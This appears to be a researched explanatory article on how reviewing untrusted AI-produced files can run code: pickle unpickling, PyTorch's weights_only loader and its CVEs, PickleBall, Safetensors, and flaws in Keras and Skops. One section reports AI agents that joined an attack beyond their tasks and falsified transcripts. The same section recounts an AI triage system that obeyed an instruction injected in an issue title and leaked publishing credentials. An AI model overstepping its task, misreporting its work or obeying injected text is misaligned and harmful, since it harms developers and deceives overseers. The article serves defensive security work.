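# When inspecting untrusted AI-generated files runs the code inside them

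## Why reading a file can run code

AI systems deliver much of their work as files, such as source code, model weights, notebooks, software packages and spreadsheets. People and programs check these files before anyone relies on them. For many file types, inspecting the file can itself do harm, though it is often assumed to be harmless. Loading a model, importing a Python module, installing a package or opening a project folder in an editor can run commands that the file's author chose, sometimes before the person checking the file has read a line of it.

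An artifact here is any file or folder that an AI system produced and that someone must check. A reviewer is the person or program that inspects the artifact before trusting it, such as a human engineer or an automated test server. The danger is arbitrary code execution, in which commands chosen by the file's maker run with the permissions of whoever opened the file. Permissions are the operating system's rules about what a program may read, change and contact. A program normally inherits the permissions of the user who started it, so code running inside a reviewer's tool can do nearly anything the reviewer could do from the same account. Plans for supervising AI systems usually assume that reviewers can read the systems' outputs safely.

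### Data, programs and the software that reads them

A file is a sequence of bytes, and whether those bytes act as data or as a program depends on the software that reads them. Cohen (1987) made this point in *Computer Viruses*: "information only has meaning in its interpretation". For example, suppose a text file contains one line of Python that deletes a folder. Opening the file in a text editor displays the line, but opening it with the Python interpreter, a program that carries out written commands directly, deletes the folder.

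Cohen also described the harmless extreme, a system that only displays files. It cannot modify any file, so nothing a file contains can infect it. Cohen thought such a system might suit a fixed database or a mail service, but certainly not a development environment. Most review of AI work happens in development environments. A reviewer who wants to know whether a program works, or how well a model performs, has to do more than display it.

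Early computers kept instructions distinct from the data they worked on, some of them in separate banks of memory, according to *Guidelines on Active Content and Mobile Code* (Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone, 2008), a draft from the US standards institute NIST. Spreadsheet formulas, word-processor macros, database queries and web scripts later put commands inside files that people think of as documents. The draft uses the term "active content" for documents that can trigger actions without anyone knowingly invoking them. It suggests that these files keep surprising users because they look like paper on screen, and people assume they are as safe as paper.

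Even a file with no commands in it influences how the software that opens it behaves. First, a parser reads the file's bytes and works out their structure according to the rules of the format. If an image file declares a width and a height, the parser uses those numbers, which the file's author chose, to decide how much memory to set aside and how many times to repeat its inner loop. In *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) argue more generally that every input is a program for the code that consumes it. One of their examples is the bookkeeping data in Linux executables, which the system uses to arrange a program in memory. This data is Turing-complete, meaning that it can in principle express any computation.

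The claim is too broad if taken literally, because a plain text file "programs" a text editor in the same sense without putting anyone's passwords at risk. The danger depends on how many different things a file can make the program that reads it do, and whether anyone can list them in advance. Bratus and colleagues make this distinction too. An engineer can work out every state a parser might enter if the format is simple and the parser matches it closely. No one can do this for hand-written code that parses a complicated format, and an attacker may be able to use some of the unlisted states.

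### Acts of inspection, in order

Ways of inspecting an artifact fall on a rough scale, from barely interpreting its bytes to handing it complete control.

| Act | What the software does | What the file's author can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or hashing | Moves the bytes, or computes a short fingerprint from them | Little beyond how long the job takes |
| Showing plain text | Turns bytes into characters and draws them | What appears on the screen |
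| Parsing | Works out the file's structure | Which parts of the parser run, and on what values |
| Rendering | Parses the file, then builds a page or picture from it | The layout, and any embedded script that the viewer permits |
| Loading | Rebuilds a program's objects in memory | Which objects appear and, in some formats, which functions run to build them |
| Importing | Brings a code module into a running program | The code that runs as the module comes in |
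| Installing | Unpacks or builds a package and sets it up | Any build or install commands in the package |
| Running | Executes the program | Everything the account allows |

Loading is called deserialization when it means rebuilding a program's objects from a stored file. Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University Nijmegen, lists "parsed", "decoded", "interpreted" and "deserialised" in lecture slides as names for much the same thing, happening to the same input at successive layers of software. The table sorts acts by how much interpretation they involve, which is only a guide to danger, because a badly written image viewer can be riskier than a well-written loader for a format that holds only numbers.

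A tool's reputation is a poor guide to where it belongs on this scale. Security analysts have long used a small utility called strings to pull readable text out of suspicious files. Zalewski (2014), in *vulnerabilities in libbfd (CVE-2014-beats-me)*, pointed out that many of them thought it simply scanned for printable characters. The Linux version, part of the GNU Binutils suite for handling executable files, actually used the suite's shared library to parse the file and find the sections most likely to contain text. A quick round of automated testing showed that the library failed on malformed files in ways that an attacker could probably exploit.

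The maintainers responded within five days. *Just a reminder to never run ldd or strings on untrusted binaries* (Fernandez, 2024) reproduces the note that accompanied their change. They wrote that strings would now scan the whole file by default without parsing its structure, because the library "almost certainly still contains" memory errors and people often use the tool on malicious code. The change moved strings up the table, to an act that interprets less of the file, but the maintainers did not claim to have repaired the library.

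A second utility, ldd, lists the shared libraries that a Linux program needs. According to Linux man-pages' *ldd(1)*, some versions may try to get that list by running the program, so no one should use ldd on an untrusted file. The original implementation did this until version 2.27 of the GNU C library, although most Linux distributions shipped a modified one that did not.

Staying near the top of the table carries its own risk, because two programs can read one file differently. Bratus and colleagues describe a family of Android flaws in which one component checked the signature on a compressed package and another installed it. The two components disagreed about what the package contained, so unsigned content was installed. A reviewer's viewer and the software that eventually uses the file can disagree in the same way, and the user then gets a different reading of the file from the one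 the reviewer approved.

### Execution by design and flaws in readers

The ldd manual recommends a different tool, objdump, for untrusted files. But objdump is part of GNU Binutils, the suite whose parsing library had worried Zalewski. The suite's *Binutils Security Process* says that the tools assume trusted input and that anyone examining potentially malicious files should do so in a sandbox, which limits what a running program can read, change or contact. Both pieces of advice are sound, but they address different causes of the same harm, which need different remedies.

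Some formats and tools run code by design. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, has traditionally stored them with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, whose files contain instructions that the reader carries out. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code. The developers do not regard the dangers listed there as vulnerabilities in PyTorch, so reviewers can't rely on a patch to remove them. The remedy is a tool or format that cannot run code, such as Safetensors, a format for model weights that Hugging Face developed. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* presents preventing code execution from model files as the format's main security benefit.

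Other cases come from flaws in file readers that were designed to be safe. PyTorch also offers a restricted loader, which permits only a fixed list of operations and object types. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a mistake in that loader that let a malicious model file corrupt memory and potentially run arbitrary code. As of January 30, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation, but it rated the technical impact as total. Version 2.10.0 fixed the mistake, so a reviewer running an older version should upgrade.

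A patch removes one known flaw but leaves the unknown ones in place, so a security boundary is still needed. The Binutils developers disagreed about how far to take this while drafting their policy in April 2023. One participant thought it reasonable to assume that no attack is possible when running objdump, or even cat, the standard command for printing a file. Siddhesh Poyarekar replied that handling untrusted content without a sandbox is fundamentally unsafe, and that opening a malicious file in objdump differs little from running a malicious script. The exchange, in *RFC*, also produced a more modest argument that the project could not promise its tools would withstand everything they ought to.

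Objdump is plainly riskier than cat, since it parses a complicated format and cat copies bytes. But a reviewer cannot rely on a guarantee that the binutils maintainers decline to give. The maintainers do not class bugs in their inspection tools as security bugs, so these bugs do not get the priority that security bugs receive. As a result, fixes for the tools that reviewers use on hostile files may come later than fixes for the rest of the suite.

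Design and bugs often both play a part in the same piece of software. PyTorch's restricted loader is meant to restrict a format that runs code by design, and the flaw of January 2026 was a bug in that loader. Poll's slides suggest that this keeps happening because over-expressive formats need complicated parsers, and complicated hand-written parsers have bugs. To tell the two causes apart, a reviewer can imagine reporting the behaviour to the maintainers. If they would reply that the software works as documented, the code runs by design and the reviewer needs a different tool.

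### How an artifact comes to be harmful

An AI system may put harmful code into what it delivers, either by mistake or as part of behaviour that its developers did not intend. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks, and that some falsified parts of their own transcripts, which is a reason not to assume good faith.

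An AI system that behaves as its developers hoped can still produce something dangerous, because much of the material it uses comes from outside sources. It reads web pages, bug reports and other people's code, any of which may contain text written to be taken as an instruction. It also picks dependencies, the outside packages its code relies on, and an attacker may have tampered with one.

Both problems appeared in a single incident in February 2026. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), drawing on a grith.ai blog post, reports that an attacker wrote an instruction into the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding tool. An AI system that sorted incoming reports followed the instruction, and the attacker obtained the credential for publishing Cline to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. An altered release, version 2.3.0, followed. According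 to an advisory listed in the AI Incident Database, its modified install script put a separate AI agent called OpenClaw on the user's machine. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was removed. A coding agent that had added Cline to a project during those hours would have passed the altered script on to its reviewer without any ill intent in its reasoning.

### What the reviewer stands to lose

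The most immediate loss is of credentials. Passwords, access tokens and signing keys often sit in files or settings that any program running under the reviewer's account can read. On March 1, 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation warned of a campaign called "hackerbot-claw" against GitHub Actions, a service that many projects use to test proposed changes automatically (OpenSSF, 2026). Some projects had set up those tests so that code submitted by strangers ran with privileged access. The attackers submitted changes, and the automated checks meant to examine them before anyone accepted them ran the code, which leaked the credentials.

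SC Media reported that the campaign had compromised at least half a dozen widely used projects since February 20, including some from Microsoft and DataDog, and that Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, had the worst damage. The account behind the campaign described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The danger to the projects would have been the same if a person had typed every submission.

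Code that runs during a check, with the checker's permissions, may also be able to change the verdict by rewriting test results, editing logs or altering the files being checked. A pass from a compromised reviewer is worse than no review, because other people will act on it.

Code that runs during a review may also reach the machines that the reviewer can reach: internal servers, shared storage, package registries and colleagues' projects. Cohen's paper explains why this matters. If information can pass from one user to a second, and from the second to a third, it can pass from the first to the third, whether or not the second user knows it. Reviewers are in that middle position because of their job, and a review server that handles deliveries from twenty projects under one account connects those projects, so one bad artifact may reach them all. Inspection needs no elevated privileges, so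 nobody should do it from an account that has them. The Binutils maintainers give this advice for their own tools, but it applies well beyond them.

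## Pickle files and how PyTorch loads them

Many people still exchange AI models as pickle files, and PyTorch's torch.save function writes them by default. A reviewer who checks model weights is therefore likely to come across one eventually.

### Unpickling, step by step

Pickling turns an object into a stream of bytes, and unpickling rebuilds the object from them. The stream is a short program for a stack machine, a simple interpreter that keeps its working values in a stack. Each instruction adds to the top of the stack or removes from it. When the program ends, unpickling returns the value on top.

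A harmless example is a file containing the pickled date May 1, 2026. In version 4 of the format, the default from Python 3.8 to 3.13, the file is 43 bytes long. The table lists its instructions in order, omitting a few bookkeeping lines.

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | The pile afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 4 | Notes the version of the format | Empty |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE 'datetime' | Adds a piece of text | 'datetime' |
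| SHORT_BINUNICODE 'date' | Adds a second piece of text | 'datetime', 'date' |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes off both names, imports the module datetime and fetches date from it | The class date |
| SHORT_BINBYTES | Adds four bytes: 7, 234, 5 and 1 | The class date, four bytes |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the bytes up as an argument | The class date, its argument |
| REDUCE | Takes off both and calls date with the argument | The date May 1, 2026 |
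| STOP | Returns the top of the pile | Empty |

The four bytes hold the date itself: 7 × 256 + 234 gives 2026, and the month and day follow.

Most of these instructions only move values around, but STACK_GLOBAL turns a name in the file into a working function or class on the machine loading the file. REDUCE then calls that function or class with arguments that also come from the file. When a program saves a date, the date class's `__reduce__` method supplies both the function or class to call and its arguments. But anyone can write a pickle file by hand, and the format does not require the named function to build an object. Python's official *pickle* documentation explains that unpickling by default imports any class or function it finds in the data, and demonstrates this with a one-line stream that makes the computer loading it run a shell command.

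Pickle stores functions and classes by name only, so a malicious file may contain no source code for a reviewer to find. It only has to name functions already on the reviewer's machine, and a standard Python installation has many that can start programs or delete files.

Python makes the call while it is still rebuilding the object, before the loading function returns. A review script that loads a file and then checks whether the result is a date, or a model of the right shape, checks too late to prevent the call.

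Reviewers can read the instructions without carrying them out. Python includes a disassembler, pickletools, which prints a listing much like the table above. According to the tutorial site Real Python, it works without importing or creating the objects stored in the file. The pickle module has a similarly named command that also displays a file's contents, but it does so by unpickling the file. Python's *pickletools* documentation describes the disassembler as the safer option for files from untrusted sources, because it "does not execute pickle bytecode".

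A pickled date is easy to judge from its listing, but a model file is harder because it may reference dozens of functions and classes, and the reviewer has to know what each one does.

### What the maintainers advise

The pickle documentation opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." For untrusted data, it suggests JSON, a plain text format, because reading JSON does not in itself let the data run code. For files that someone might have altered in transit, it suggests a cryptographic signature. A signature can show that nobody changed a file after the AI system produced it, but this does little for a reviewer who doubts what the AI system put there.

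PyTorch's developers treat models as programs. Their *Security Policy* for release 2.6 recommends distributing a model's weights separately from its Python code and running untrusted models in a sandbox. It rates Safetensors as the safest format for weights, and describes PyTorch's own restricted loader as "secure to our knowledge" but with a much larger attack surface than Safetensors. According to the policy, loading an untrusted file with the restriction off "MUST never be done".

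The manual page for PyTorch's *torch.load* function is stricter, advising users never to load data from an untrusted source even though the restricted loader is now the default. A reviewer whose job is to open untrusted files can't follow that advice literally. The policy is more practical because it pairs the restricted loader with a sandbox, which limits the damage if the loader fails.

### The restricted loader

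The pickle documentation also describes how to build a restricted loader. Pickle looks up every class or function through one method, `find_class`, which a programmer can override to check each name against a list. The documentation's example permits five harmless built-in types and refuses everything else.

PyTorch's version is a setting called weights_only, which the developers added to torch.load in version 1.13, in late 2022. It suits the way PyTorch stores models. A PyTorch model file, or checkpoint, is normally a ZIP archive that holds the model's numbers in separate files, along with a single pickle file that describes how to put them together. Nearly all of a large checkpoint is therefore numbers, which can't run code, and rebuilding them takes only a few functions.

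With the setting on, the loader replaces Python's stack machine with a stricter one. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* says the stricter machine cannot import anything while it loads a file, and uses only the functions and classes that a state dict needs. A state dict is a dictionary that matches the name of each part of a model with a tensor, a grid of numbers. The permitted items listed in the loader's source code, PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, include a type for model parameters, two standard Python containers and the functions that rebuild tensors. Users can also permit other classes and functions they trust.

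The setting was optional for its first two years, and most people who called torch.load without reading the documentation got the unrestricted version. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki called that default "inherently unsafe" and cited an incident at ByteDance. By this account, an intern attacked large training runs, partly by planting code in model checkpoints. Those files came from inside the company, so a rule against loading files from outside would not have stopped the attack.

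Version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025, made the restricted loader the default (PyTorch, 2025). PyTorch had warned users of the change since version 2.4. State dicts of ordinary tensors still load as before. Files that contain a whole model object now fail to load, and files with specialised tensor types or arrays from NumPy, Python's main numerical library, need additions to the loader's allowlist. The new default does not apply when a program passes torch.load its own unpickling module.

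When the loader refuses a file, its error message lists two options: turn the restriction off, or add the missing class or function to the list of allowed names. According to the message, the first "will likely succeed" but can result in arbitrary code execution, and users should do either only if they trust the source. But the unsafe option is listed first, and someone who wants the file open, or an automated reviewer instructed to load and test a model, could take it. A review setup should record the refusal as a finding and leave the decision to someone who has read the list of refused names.

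PyTorch has a function that produces this list by disassembling the pickle file. The list can be incomplete because some types, such as certain NumPy number types, appear only while the instructions run. Even if a user approves every name on the list, PyTorch may still refuse to load the file.

### Two flaws in the restricted loader

The security researcher Ji'an Zhou has found two serious flaws in the restricted loader. The first, CVE-2025-32434, let a model file run commands on the user's machine even with weights_only switched on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable. In a report included in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), Zhou pointed out that people turned the setting on because PyTorch's documentation called it safe.

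PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the restricted loader the default. Everyone who had chosen the restricted loader in earlier versions had still been exposed to the flaw. The advisory appeared on April 18, 2025, eleven weeks after the fix.

The second flaw is CVE-2026-24747, the memory corruption that version 2.10.0 fixed in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader did not check whether some instructions suited the types of object it applied them to, or whether the amount of data a file declared matched the amount it contained. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on an older version of the severity scale. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), the US government's record, appeared on January 27, six days after the date on PyTorch's 2.10 release announcement.

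Both were flaws in a reader that was meant to be safe, and the maintainers fixed them. They have treated other reports differently. GitLab's *PyTorch*, a list of advisories for the library, includes a withdrawn advisory about PyTorch's system for passing objects between machines, which also rebuilt the objects without security checks. According to the withdrawal notice, the advisory "describes known functionality of PyTorch", so the code execution was by design and no patch was due.

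The first of the two flaws let commands run despite the list of permitted functions. The second did not depend on calling a forbidden function, so a shorter list would not necessarily have prevented it. The loader still has to interpret instructions that the file's author wrote, and its code for handling permitted instructions can contain mistakes.

PyTorch's developers acknowledged this risk before the second flaw became public, adding the limits of weights_only to PyTorch's security policy and manual on October 27, 2025. According to the current documentation, the setting does not stop a file from crashing or stalling the program, and memory corruption "might still be possible". A file can also load cleanly and still produce an unexpected object that corrupts memory when later code uses it. One of the documentation's examples involves sparse tensors, which save space by storing only some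 of their values along with each value's position. If a file supplies false positions and the user's code builds a sparse tensor from them, the program may read or write outside the memory set aside for it. The loader now checks the positions in any sparse tensor stored in the file, but it can't check one that the user's code builds afterwards.

Fixes also take time to reach users. Debian's security tracker lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a widely used Linux system, as vulnerable to the 2026 flaw. One of them, bookworm, provides version 1.13.1, which predates both fixes. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 on September 2, 2026. Debian's tracker also lists newer reports from 2026 about other PyTorch functions that load files, with no fix in any Debian release. A reviewer should check the PyTorch version on the review machine before relying on weights_only, especially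 if PyTorch came from the operating system's packages.

### Why libraries switch the restriction off

A restricted loader protects only the people who use it, and many models do not load with the restriction on. To measure how many, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, surveyed repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They did this ten times over about two years, and the last survey, in March 2025, covered 16,661 repositories.

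About 44.9% of these repositories contained at least one pickle file, judging by file extensions. Repositories with only pickle models received more than 400 million downloads a month. Those with both pickle and Safetensors models received 1.7 billion, but the count does not show which format people used. Downloads of pickle models were still rising. These figures are more than a year and a half old, so the share may have changed.

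New models often come with pickle files too. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out as Safetensors files, but Kellas and colleagues found versions that other people had trained further and republished with an extra pickle file containing the settings for the additional training. A reviewer therefore still needs to check the other files in the folder, even when the weights are in a safe format.

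To find out how often the restricted loader refuses popular models, the researchers took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models. They listed the functions and classes in each model without running it and compared them with PyTorch's default list. Of the 1,426 repositories they could examine, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would refuse. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the last month of the study. The refusals came from just 36 functions and classes, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

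The quickest way for a library's makers to keep such models working is to switch the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, switches it off whenever it loads a model. One of Flair's models, which finds names of people and places in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless after reading its instructions and the library's source code, which few users would do for one file.

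A user of such a library may never see a warning, because the unsafe call to torch.load is inside the library's code. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a note on this problem in PyTorch Lightning, a widely used framework for training models. Lightning loaded checkpoints, configurations and sometimes metadata through torch.load without requiring the weights_only setting. CERT/CC treats this as a vulnerability in Lightning, even though PyTorch documents the unrestricted mode as dangerous. That seems right, since a Lightning user would have no reason to read PyTorch's manual.

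Libraries can avoid the problem by adding their own types to the permitted list. Megatron Core, a library for training large models, does this, according to NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*. For one kind of data, NVIDIA's library has its own loader, which accepts only plain Python containers, numbers and the basic parts of PyTorch tensors.

Reviewers can also make every call to torch.load use the restricted loader, even when a library's code specifies the unrestricted one, by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1 before starting Python. Some harmless models will then fail to load, but this is less of a problem during review than in production. The variable does not affect code that calls Python's pickle module directly.

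### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, to reduce the number of harmless models that a restricted loader rejects. PyTorch uses the same default allowlist for every model, whereas PickleBall generates one for each library from the library's source code.

PickleBall starts from the definition of a model class, which the library publishes even though the program that trained a particular model usually stays private. It finds the types of all the values such a model can hold, then repeats this for each of those types until it finds no new ones. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall records the function that the method returns. This produces a list of names that a model file may import, and a much shorter list of those it may also call.

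The second part of the tool replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the lists. When a file refers to a name that is not on them, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in the object and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. This helps with models that contain leftover training data, such as optimiser settings, that isn't needed to run them. Twelve Flair models loaded for this reason, despite gaps in PickleBall's list.

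The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones from 16 libraries. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. They counted a benign model as a success only if it loaded, performed a task and gave the same result as it did without restrictions.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and handled 201 of the 252 benign ones, or 79.8%. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model, but loaded only 157 benign ones (62.3%). Its failures all came from four libraries:

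| Library | Benign models tested | PyTorch's restricted loader | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |

PickleBall succeeded on 46 of the 95 models that PyTorch's loader refused. Most of its remaining failures were in the two YOLO libraries, which recognise objects in images and refer to the same Python class by different names in different places. Two models from MeloTTS, a speech library, loaded but failed when the researchers ran them, because the library then opened a second pickle file. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the danger has passed once the first file is open.

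PickleBall increased loading time by an average of 2.62% compared with the unpickler written in Python. Python normally uses a faster unpickler written in C, so the slowdown in ordinary use may be larger. Making a list took 14 seconds for the median library, and users need to repeat it only when the library changes. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

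The perfect score against malicious models is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of those files came from attackers who had never heard of PickleBall and called obviously dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions or giving them unusual arguments. They knew of no such attack, and they raise the same concern about PyTorch's restricted loader. PickleBall's lists leave some room for such an attack, since they permitted at least 61 functions and classes, while the models in the test called between 2 and 11 different ones, depending on the library.

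PickleBall also assumes that the library is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a well-known library that the reviewer installed independently. But an AI system that builds a new kind of model may deliver the class definition along with the weights, and a list derived from that definition would permit whatever its author wrote into it. The reviewer then has to examine the code first or ask for the weights alone as a state dict.

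## Other model formats and code shipped with models

A model's weights need a program to combine them. A reviewer who asks for only the weights, to avoid running an unknown author's code, still needs that program. Some file formats store the whole model instead, which can bring back the risk of running code.

### Weights alone and whole models

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats that five widely used machine learning libraries recommend. It separates self-contained formats, which hold everything needed to restore a model, from formats that hold only part of it, usually the weights. It also separates formats that store program objects directly, as pickle does, from formats that describe a model in a data language such as JSON.

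A weights file can be a plain list of numbers because it doesn't specify which calculations the neural network does with them or in what order. A file that restores the whole model has to include that information, either as code or as a description that the loader turns into code.

The danger of a model file written in JSON depends on how much the file can express. XGBoost, a library that builds models out of decision trees, gives every model the same basic structure and already contains all the code, so its JSON files only need to supply the details of each model. Deep learning researchers keep inventing new kinds of layer, so a format that can restore any neural network needs a way to refer to functions its designers never listed. If a JSON file can name any function on the reviewer's machine and supply the arguments, it can do much the same harm as a pickle file.

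| Format | What it restores | How it describes the model | Can it run code by design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Weights | It doesn't | No |
| XGBoost's JSON format | Whole model | Details of a fixed structure | No |
| ONNX | Whole model, for use but not usually for training | A graph of predefined operations | Unlikely |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Whole model | A graph of TensorFlow operations | Yes |
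| Keras (.keras) | Whole model | JSON that names layers, sometimes with Python code | Yes, with safe mode off |
| Skops | Whole model | JSON that names Python types and functions | Only through types the user approves |

XGBoost's JSON format omits some training settings, and the documentation recommends pickle for people who need to preserve them, so XGBoost users can still end up with pickle files.

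### Inside a Safetensors file

A Safetensors file has three parts, according to the library's reference documentation, *Crate safetensors* on Docs.rs. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the data. It may also contain free-form notes, but only as pairs of text strings. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

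A post on the developer site Zenn prints the header of SmolLM-135M, a small language model. The header is 30,368 bytes long, and the weights begin 30,376 bytes into the file. The first tensor has 49,152 rows and 576 columns of 32-bit numbers. At four bytes per number, it should occupy 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the length listed in the header. A loader can make this check before it reads any weights.

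The header names no functions, so the loader has nothing to import or call. To run code, an attacker would need a flaw in the loader itself. The header's eight-byte length field can hold a value of about 18 billion billion bytes, and a loader that accepted such a length might run out of memory. To prevent this, the library rejects any header over 100 MB, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* project page.

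The simple layout also lets a program fetch the list of tensors with a few small web requests, without downloading the weights, as Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains. Before loading anything, a reviewer can compare this list with the model the AI system was supposed to build.

### The 2023 audit and the 2026 move

In March 2023 the research group EleutherAI hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the Safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on it. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. None was a critical flaw that let a model file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

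Most notably, the auditors found that the loader did not check whether the header accounted for all the data. Someone could add bytes to the end of a file and the loader would still accept it. The same file could then be valid in a second format, so two programs could read different models from it. Hugging Face added the missing check.

The finding of undetermined severity was that a tool for converting PyTorch checkpoints to Safetensors was vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. A converter has to open the old file before it can write the new one, so reviewers who convert a pickle file for safety should do it inside a sandbox.

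Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended that a later version of the format drop JSON, because JSON parsers disagree about unusual input, but Hugging Face has kept it. The Docs.rs documentation now includes a rule against two entries with the same name, with the caveat "Not all parsers may respect this." A reviewer who reads the header with a general JSON tool could therefore see a different list of tensors from the one the official library uses.

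The audit is useful evidence about the design, but it covered only one version of the library, from more than three years ago. The auditors rated memory safety as strong, partly because the library is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. They rated the checking of untrusted input as weak, and the developers then added checks and tests.

Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on April 8, 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, and Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work. The format did not change, so the move did not affect the safety of existing files. The maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers on using Safetensors within PyTorch. If PyTorch eventually saved models in this format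 by default, reviewers would receive fewer pickle files.

### ONNX and SavedModel

ONNX and SavedModel both store a model as a graph of operations with data flowing between them, but they differ in what those operations can do.

ONNX is a format that lets developers move models between libraries. Its graphs use a limited set of predefined machine learning operations, although outside libraries can add more. The documentation of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing its models. But many scikit-learn models have no ONNX equivalent, and a converted model loses its original Python object, so the format is better suited to using a model than to training it further.

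SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format, is a folder that contains a graph, the weights and sometimes other files. TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for untrusted models. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others that used ordinary TensorFlow operations to access files and the network. Those operations ran when someone used the model, after it had loaded, so a reviewer who loads a SavedModel without incident still needs a sandbox to test it.

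### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, are both designed to restore whole models safely. Some Keras models contain Lambda layers, which can hold any Python code. Keras's safe mode, which is on by default, is supposed to stop the loader from rebuilding that code. If a file contains types that Skops doesn't already trust, Skops lists them and won't load the file until the user approves them.

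Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of Keras and Skops and found six flaws that could each let a malicious model run code as it loaded. Before their work, nobody had registered a vulnerability in the .keras format or its safe mode, and Skops had only one. They reported the flaws privately to the maintainers.

| Library | Mistake | CVE number | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader barely checked which Python functions a file named | CVE-2025-1550 | Version 3.9 limited imports to trusted modules |
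| Keras | A file could misuse functions inside those trusted modules | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Keras checked the type of each imported object and blocked some of its own functions |
| Keras | The loader ignored safe mode for files in the older HDF5 format | CVE-2025-9905 | Version 3.11.3 applied safe mode to them |
| Skops | The safety check did not cover everything the loader used to access an object's attributes | CVE-2025-54413 | Version 0.12.0 checked the missing part and showed it to the user |
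| Skops | The safety check and the loader disagreed about which function a file named | CVE-2025-54412 | Version 0.12.0 made them agree |
| Skops | A documentation feature silently used an unrestricted pickle-based loader for some files | CVE-2025-54886 | Version 0.13.0 required the user's permission |

The second Keras flaw bypassed the fix for the first. That fix limited imports to Keras's own modules, but those modules contained functions that an attacker could misuse. OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 as vulnerable, so people who had upgraded to 3.9 for the first fix needed to upgrade again. Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog independently reported part of this flaw.

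With the first two Skops flaws, a user could read the list of types carefully, approve only harmless ones and still run the attacker's code, because the list did not match what the loader would do. The third Skops flaw and the HDF5 flaw came from support for older formats. In both cases the library used a less protected loader without telling the user.

Google's open source security team handled the Keras reports. It closed the one about the older HDF5 format as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The team added that it did not speak for Keras. The researchers then contacted the Keras developers, who accepted the report and extended safe mode to HDF5 files.

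The Keras developers were right to fix the flaw, since the fix blocks an easy attack. But Google's advice is safer for a reviewer to follow, and later flaws support it. *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (MITRE, April 2026) describes how a .keras file could make the library load a SavedModel chosen by an attacker, even with safe mode on. The attacker's code then ran when the user ran the model. Version 3.13.2 fixed this flaw.

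Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-12481* (July 2026) describes a mistake in Keras 3.14.0. Some functions allowed Lambda code when the calling program had not turned safe mode on or off, although Keras should have blocked the code by default. Kodem's *CVE-2026-12481* lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as the fixed versions.

Digregorio and colleagues found that after version 3.9 came out, Keras releases from 2023 still had many more downloads than most of the newer ones. They treat this as only a hint of slow adoption, because download counts do not show who is loading untrusted models.

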